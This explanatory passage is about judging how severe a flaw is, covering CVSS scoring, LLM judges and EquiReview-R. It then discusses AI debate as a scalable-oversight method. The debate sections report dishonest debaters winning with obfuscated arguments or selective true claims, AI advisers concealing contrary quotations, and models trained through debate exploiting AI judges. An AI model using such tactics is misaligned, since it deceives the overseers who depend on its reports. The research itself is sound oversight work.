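How useful the weights are therefore depends on how consistent the grades are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well annotators agreed on the location and severity of errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between pairs of people was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement between four language models and people ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors and from 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones.

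Defining each severity grade in writing can help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models graded how much it would matter if a doctor's notes left out a particular fact. Two models grading without a written scale had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.18, while a different pair using one reached 0.66. The improvement can't all be attributed to the scale, because the two pairs also graded different facts. The models also graded more severely with the scale than without it, and better agreement doesn't show which level of severity was right. The best evidence for the scale is that two clinicians who applied it to 32 findings matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

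Developers increasingly score AI answers with rubrics weighted by experts. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and law specialists wrote separate criteria for each question and weighted each one from −10 to 10. Other experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Such weights matter because several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one if all are weighted equally, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out.

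Unequal weights alone don't prevent this if there are enough minor criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, deals with the problem by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score. Adding ten more formatting checks then makes each one count for less, without making formatting as a whole count for more. A correct final calculation is worth 10.36% of the score, about 130 times as much as the right file extension (0.08%).

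Experts can also choose poor weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics and found that 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was GPT-5.5 playing five characters, so some of the ten cases may be the panel's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

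### How consistently people and models apply CVSS

The best-known severity scale in software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. An assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability:

- how an attacker reaches the vulnerable software
- how difficult the attack is
- what access the attacker needs beforehand
- whether a user has to do something
- whether the damage crosses into parts of the system that a different authority controls
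- how much the attack harms the confidentiality of data
- how much it harms the integrity of data
- how much it harms the availability of the software

A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low, those from 4 to 6.9 medium, those from 7 to 8.9 high, and those from 9 up critical. This base score covers how hard an attack is and how much damage it could do, but not how many people use the vulnerable feature. Optional scores adjust it for an organisation's circumstances.

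The answer to one scoring question can change a flaw's severity level. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker full control of a program, is easy to exploit, and needs neither prior access nor a user's help. In version 3.1 of CVSS, it scores 9.8 (critical) if the attack comes over the network and 8.4 (high) if the attack counts as local.

Professionals often disagree when they score the same vulnerability. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. For a flaw that an attacker exploits with a malicious PDF file, about 60% of those asked called the attack local and 40% called it a network attack, since the file usually arrives by email or download. They also split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage extends to components under a different security authority, for all five vulnerabilities in the survey.

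Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The researchers had chosen vulnerabilities they expected to cause disagreement, so ratings of ordinary ones may be steadier. Years of experience made no difference, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

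Language models also have trouble judging some parts of severity. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 31,000 short descriptions of vulnerabilities. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time about whether the attack requires a user to do something, but only 72% of the time about what access the attacker needs. It was right about the difficulty of the attack 84.7% of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have been right 83.9% of the time. The models often made the same mistakes, so combining their answers helped only a little.

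Some severity errors are only arithmetic. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, without special training, the score a model wrote matched the score calculated from its own eight answers in just 3.4% of cases. Calculating the severity level from those answers, instead of using the model's own label, raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%.

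The remaining errors tend to overstate severity. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, with up to four kinds of prompt each, on 240 full vulnerability reports that researchers had submitted for rewards. The best combination of model and prompt got the severity level right in 49.6% of cases, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination gave at least 45% of the reports too high a score. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity vulnerabilities.

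Feng and colleagues read four reports closely and traced such errors to three causes. The models treated harm that a report mentioned as possible as if it had been shown, confused severe damage with damage that affects something under another authority's control, and assumed the worst case when information was missing. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires ruling out every worse route, and a bug report seldom contains the evidence to do that.

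Most of these models are now old, and the researchers tested a current one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One report described a website that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers gave it a version of the report that separated the observed effect from the claimed consequences, the score fell to 4.2. It is hard to call either score wrong, because one public database had scored the same flaw 8.1 and another 3.5.

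curl's maintainers, who use four broad levels instead, object that CVSS's questions tend to produce high scores for any program that uses the network, and that assessors can't enter the fact that a problem affects very few users or only an unusual platform. A single number also can't fit billions of installations that people use in different ways.

Other people then add the missing scores. In late 2024, curl's maintainers graded one vulnerability as low because it required unusual circumstances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 9.1, which is critical, and security websites began reporting a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or less, since he could get 5.3 from the calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed its score to 3.4 without explanation.

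This case supports the maintainers' complaint that people who don't know a program apply the scale badly. Nobody has tested the maintainers' own four levels as Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS, so we don't know whether those levels are consistent. An outsider who disagrees with a CVSS score can at least see which of the eight answers to dispute.

### Checking each objection before looking for more

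A critic can also examine its own objections before showing them to a judge. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EquiReview-R, a system that does this for scientific papers. EquiReview-R starts from a review by another AI system, E3, which is good at finding problems but leaves nearly all of its objections unresolved.

For each objection, EquiReview-R records the alleged failure, where it occurs in the paper, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the matter. It then keeps the objection, narrows it, merges it with another, removes it, or marks it as unresolved. For example, if a critic alleges that the authors used test data to choose their model, EquiReview-R looks for the passage that describes the choice and may narrow the objection to a complaint that the description is unclear.

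The system searches for more problems only after this. In one search, it reads the paper without seeing the review, so the existing objections can't influence the search. In another, it looks for aspects of the paper that the review does not yet cover.

The relevant part of severity is whether the main claim depends on the flaw. Zhang and colleagues call an objection major only if resolving it could change the validity, scope or support of a principal claim, the meaning of a central result, or the credibility of the main evaluation. They tested the system on 271 AI papers it had not seen before. A paper counted as having a major overcritique if its review still contained a major objection that the judges thought should be removed or substantially narrowed. To separate the effects of checking and extra computation, the researchers also let E3 keep searching until it had used about as much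 computation as EquiReview-R.

| System | Papers with a major overcritique | Papers with a major omission | Known issues covered | Objections per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 95.4% | 17.6 |
| E3 with equal computation | 17.3% | 13.7% | 96.1% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 8.1% | 12.5% | 95.1% | 12.9 |

Checking the objections cut the number of papers with a major overcritique from 42 to 22, while using the same computation to find more objections increased it to 47. Coverage of known issues hardly changed. When the researchers removed the checking step from EquiReview-R, the rate rose from 8.1% to 14.2%, so this step accounts for most of the improvement.

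The researchers also inserted flaws into some papers and prepared matching versions without them. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the inserted flaws and raised false objections to 3.3% of the clean versions. E3, given equal computation, found 96.7% but raised false objections to 10.8%. This test provides stronger evidence than the main comparison because the researchers knew which versions contained the flaws.

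In the main comparison, two versions of GPT-5.6 judged whether each objection was valid and whether it was major, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.74 on validity but only 0.52 on importance. Three quarters of the reduction in overcritique came from objections whose importance they agreed on, so the result doesn't depend mainly on the third model.

But all three belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. In the Nature study, AI models' judgments of significance matched one another much more than they matched scientists' judgments. EquiReview-R also had only the main text of each paper. Checking that text alone could not have revealed, for instance, that particle physicists at CERN normally keep their statistical models internal.

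The system can flag when it lacks such knowledge. At the end of a review, it stops if no unresolved objection could have major consequences, continues if another round of searching has a definite target, or defers if it needs missing material or an expert's judgment. It stopped on 142 of the 271 papers, and the judges found a major omission in 8 of these (5.6%). Allowing for chance, the upper bound on this rate was 9.9%, compared with 16.4% if the system had stopped on every paper.

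When EquiReview-R defers, it still returns the revised review, along with the unresolved objection and a description of the material or expertise needed to settle it. An expert can then start from a specific question, as Meta's engineers did when asked whether a change in behaviour was expected, instead of reviewing the whole paper again. Zhang and colleagues warn editors not to treat a deferral as a reason to reject the paper.

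## Can a second AI show the judge how much a flaw matters?

EquiReview-R has to look for evidence against its own objections. In a debate, a second AI looks for that evidence, and it wins if it convinces the judge that the critic is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to assess directly.

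### How debate works

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening too early could have picked the wrong place, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

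The debate follows a single line of argument. If the first AI responded to "Bali" by switching its answer from Alaska to Hawaii, it would lose for abandoning its first answer. This rule keeps debates short even when a full list of arguments for every destination would be enormous.

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose, for example, that an AI gives a false count of the primes below a million. It then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those two figures must be false if they add up to its count. The opponent picks a false one, the first AI splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

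In the complexity theory analogy that Saunders and colleagues later used, each extra round lets the same judge settle a harder class of problems. With enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The debaters in this analogy have unlimited computing power.

### Two debates about splitting a bill

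When a critic calls a flaw fatal, a second AI, the defender, can reply that the test is wrong, that the case is rare, or that the conclusion doesn't depend on the flaw.

Suppose the critic says that the yen bug must stop the release of the restaurant app. The defender can't deny the flaw, because the specification requires the function to count in each currency's smallest unit, so it argues that the case never arises because the app has no customers who pay in yen. The critic points out that last year's log contains 5,000 bills in yen. The defender replies that developers created all of them as tests and nobody paid them. The critic then produces a card company's record of a diner who paid 100,000 yen for a 1,000-yen lunch. The judge started with a question about the whole app but now has to decide only whether this record is genuine, and if it is, the defender loses.

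Now suppose the critic says that the crash for n = 0 is fatal because it would stop the app in the middle of a payment. The defender replies that the test is wrong and quotes the rule that n is at least 1. The rule settles the matter unless the judge is assessing the whole app, in which case the critic can add that the app sends a zero when a waiter removes every diner from a table. The defender answers that the screen won't let anyone remove the last diner, which the judge can check by trying it.

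A single fact can end these disputes because the defender said "nobody" and "never". Disputes about amounts take longer. If the two sides disagree about the total overcharge in a log of a million calls, they can repeatedly split the log in half, as with the primes, and reach a single call in about twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple average over a large dataset requires a procedure like this, and the judge has to understand how the debaters divide the data.

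Splitting works for money because the parts add up to the total. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether debate gives the right result when a judge must combine evidence in more complicated ways. Two debaters might agree on every record and still disagree about whether 10,000 delayed refunds are worse than one leaked medical bill, and no smaller fact would settle the dispute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether lying remains harder than telling the truth once a debate moves beyond statements that are easy to check. When a debate can't resolve a question, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an AI that admits this and can defend the admission.

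### Six true pixels

A critic can mislead by showing only the evidence that suits it, but an opponent can show what the critic left out. Irving and colleagues tried this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two AI players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had six. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose the ones that helped its case. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

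| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The first column of percentages shows how often the judge recognised the digit, and the other two show how often the honest player won. The tasks differ slightly, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but between two in the main version of the debate. But the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed.

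Making the liar name a digit first helped the judge a lot. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge got the digit wrong, so it could switch to any wrong digit that fit the pixels already visible. A critic has the same freedom if it can claim a program has a fatal flaw and decide later which flaw it meant.

Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the players could reveal only bright pixels. The honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. Similarly, a defender needs to be able to show tests that pass, because the defender of a reliable program would have nothing to show if both sides could show only failures.

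The experiment compared debate with showing the judge random pixels, not six pixels chosen by a liar alone, so it doesn't measure how much an opponent reduces the damage from one-sided selection. The players could also test thousands of moves on the judge before choosing one, which debaters can't do with a person.

### Quotations from a story

Several experiments have tested debate on people, using questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and someone argues for each answer using genuine quotations.

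In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 people 90 seconds with a story, long enough to search it but not to read it. With the story alone, people were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations selected by the two sides raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well didn't raise it further.

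The writers in that experiment couldn't reply to each other's arguments because they hadn't seen them. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes, but the arguments still didn't help.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) saw none of the story except short passages that the debaters revealed and the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debating team. People judged more accurately with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, partly because the model kept repeating quotations and rarely engaged with its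 opponent's points.

A few months later, AI debaters were good enough. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Judges right with both sides' arguments | Judges right in the comparison group |
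|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, no rebuttals | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | None | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |

The comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. Parrish and colleagues compared debate judges with judges who already had the story and both sides' quotations, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. In the later experiments, debate judges got all their evidence from the debaters, while the comparison judges heard from one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Much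 of debate's benefit may therefore come from having two sides search for evidence.

A judge who doesn't know how people use a program is in a similar position to one who can't read the story. A defender with access to the usage log could help by quoting the entries the critic left out.

Verified quotations can still support a false conclusion. In one story, a spaceship has captured its passengers and says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. Both writers quoted this remark. One correctly argued from it that the ship wants to deliver them to its masters unharmed. The other argued that the masters must be bounty hunters, although the story never mentions any. A rebuttal quoted a later passage in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

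With a single adviser, the judge has to find such passages by asking. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52%, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reported a share of 74%. Their advisers quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. A judge who saw no contrary evidence couldn't tell whether there was none or the adviser was hiding it.

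In debates, the most common mistake was the honest side's failure to use the best evidence, which contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 67% in the second. So an opponent corrects a selective quotation only if it finds the missing passage. Sometimes the evidence it needs isn't in the work at all. To answer GPT-5.2's objection to the CERN paper, a defender would have had to look outside it, for example at other papers from the same laboratory that leave out the same numbers.

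### Stronger models and other tasks

Newer experiments test debate on tasks where the judge can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer and argued for it, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI decided whether the answer was correct.

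The judge did better with a critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat what the critic had said without checking it. When judges from OpenAI's gpt-oss family reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

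Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides answer each other changed hardly any verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that judges were as accurate after one round as after two.

This is weak evidence against using a defender, who speaks only after the critic, because a contest solution is either right or wrong and one valid counterexample is enough to show it is wrong. A reply has more to contribute when the critic's facts are correct and only their importance is in dispute, which these experiments didn't test. The debates did show that "the test is wrong" can be a useful reply. On another programming benchmark, they exposed tests that didn't match the task descriptions, and Elasky and colleagues used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

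People can also start with the wrong opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single adviser made no significant difference.

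Even 57.6% is not much better than chance. In the story experiments, by contrast, judges had no strong opinion at the start and could rely on verified quotations. A judge who has just watched a program crash is probably more like the participants who began with a belief.

Results were mixed for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Reviewing other work, Carro and colleagues mention that models trained through debate can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, although such training has also reduced other kinds of cheating.

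The danger of more persuasive AI seems to depend on whether it has an opponent. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuaders without opponents and found that arguing for the truth gave AI systems less of an advantage than it gave people. The researchers suggest that AI's advantage from arguing for the truth may shrink further as it becomes more persuasive.

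Two AI systems could also cooperate instead of competing to persuade the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The method is meant for judges who are much weaker than the systems advising them. In a dispute about severity, the two systems might begin by agreeing that the bug is real and that its severity depends on whether anyone pays in yen.

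### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, and looked for ways a dishonest debater could win. One way was to make only true claims that together suggested something false. The opponent had to pick a claim to attack, but none was wrong.

A critic can inflate severity in the same way. It might say that the bill-splitting function violates its specification and loses customers' money, and that this happens a thousand times a year. All three claims are true of the refund bug, which costs ten dollars a year. Barnes and Christiano propose letting the opponent dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. The defender can then accept all three claims and argue only that losing ten dollars a year doesn't justify delaying a release.

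They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that contain a mistake, although neither the judge nor either debater can find it. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes nobody knows. A quick test can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime and offers two claims:

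1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both were true, the number would be prime, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand steps. The dishonest debater can allege that the honest debater's proof also contains a hard-to-find mistake.

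Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But in their physics debates, they could construct misleading arguments that they saw no easy way to tell apart from honest ones.

Suppose a critic argues that a small bug could let an attacker shut down a power grid through a chain of 200 steps. The defender knows the grid well and is sure the attack would fail, but can't say at which step. If one step is wrong and the judge has time to check ten at random, the judge will find the wrong step only 5% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge sees ten sound steps, as it would if the critic were right.

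A defender can avoid this problem if there is a short test of the conclusion. For example, a defender who fixes a bug in a data analysis and gets the same result doesn't need to find the mistake in the critic's 200 steps. Some conclusions can't be tested this way, because nobody can safely attack a real power grid, for instance. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for such random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

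### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true.

The estimator might assign each of the 200 steps in the power-grid argument a 99.5% probability of being true. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be only 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is then unconvincing even though every step looks sound. The prover can challenge a particular probability as too low or too high, and the debate moves to that step. But a prover that can't locate the mistake can't tell which probabilities are wrong either, so it has no reliable way to win.

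Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, under an assumption called stability. This assumption requires a true claim to have at least one supporting argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Without stability, small doubts could defeat true claims as well. For example, if an honest critic's argument had 200 sound steps and the estimator couldn't verify them all, it might give each step a 99.5% chance of being correct, and the whole argument would also end up at 37%.

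A critic can make its case more stable by giving separate reasons instead of one long chain. Suppose a flaw is severe if any one of three independent reasons holds, and each has a 90% probability. The chance that at least one holds is 99.9%, and it drops only to 99.7% if the estimator lowers each probability to 85%. In a chain of 200 steps that must all hold, lowering each step's probability from 99.9% to 99.5% reduces the chance that the whole chain holds from 82% to 37%.

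Some claims about severity hold even if the estimates behind them are far off. The yen bug costs 330,000 times as much as the refund bug, so it remains the worse of the two even if the critic has overestimated the number of yen bills a thousandfold. But when curl's maintainers decide whether a report describes a low-severity vulnerability or an ordinary bug, a slight change in how likely they think it is that a real program uses some strange combination of options can change the answer.
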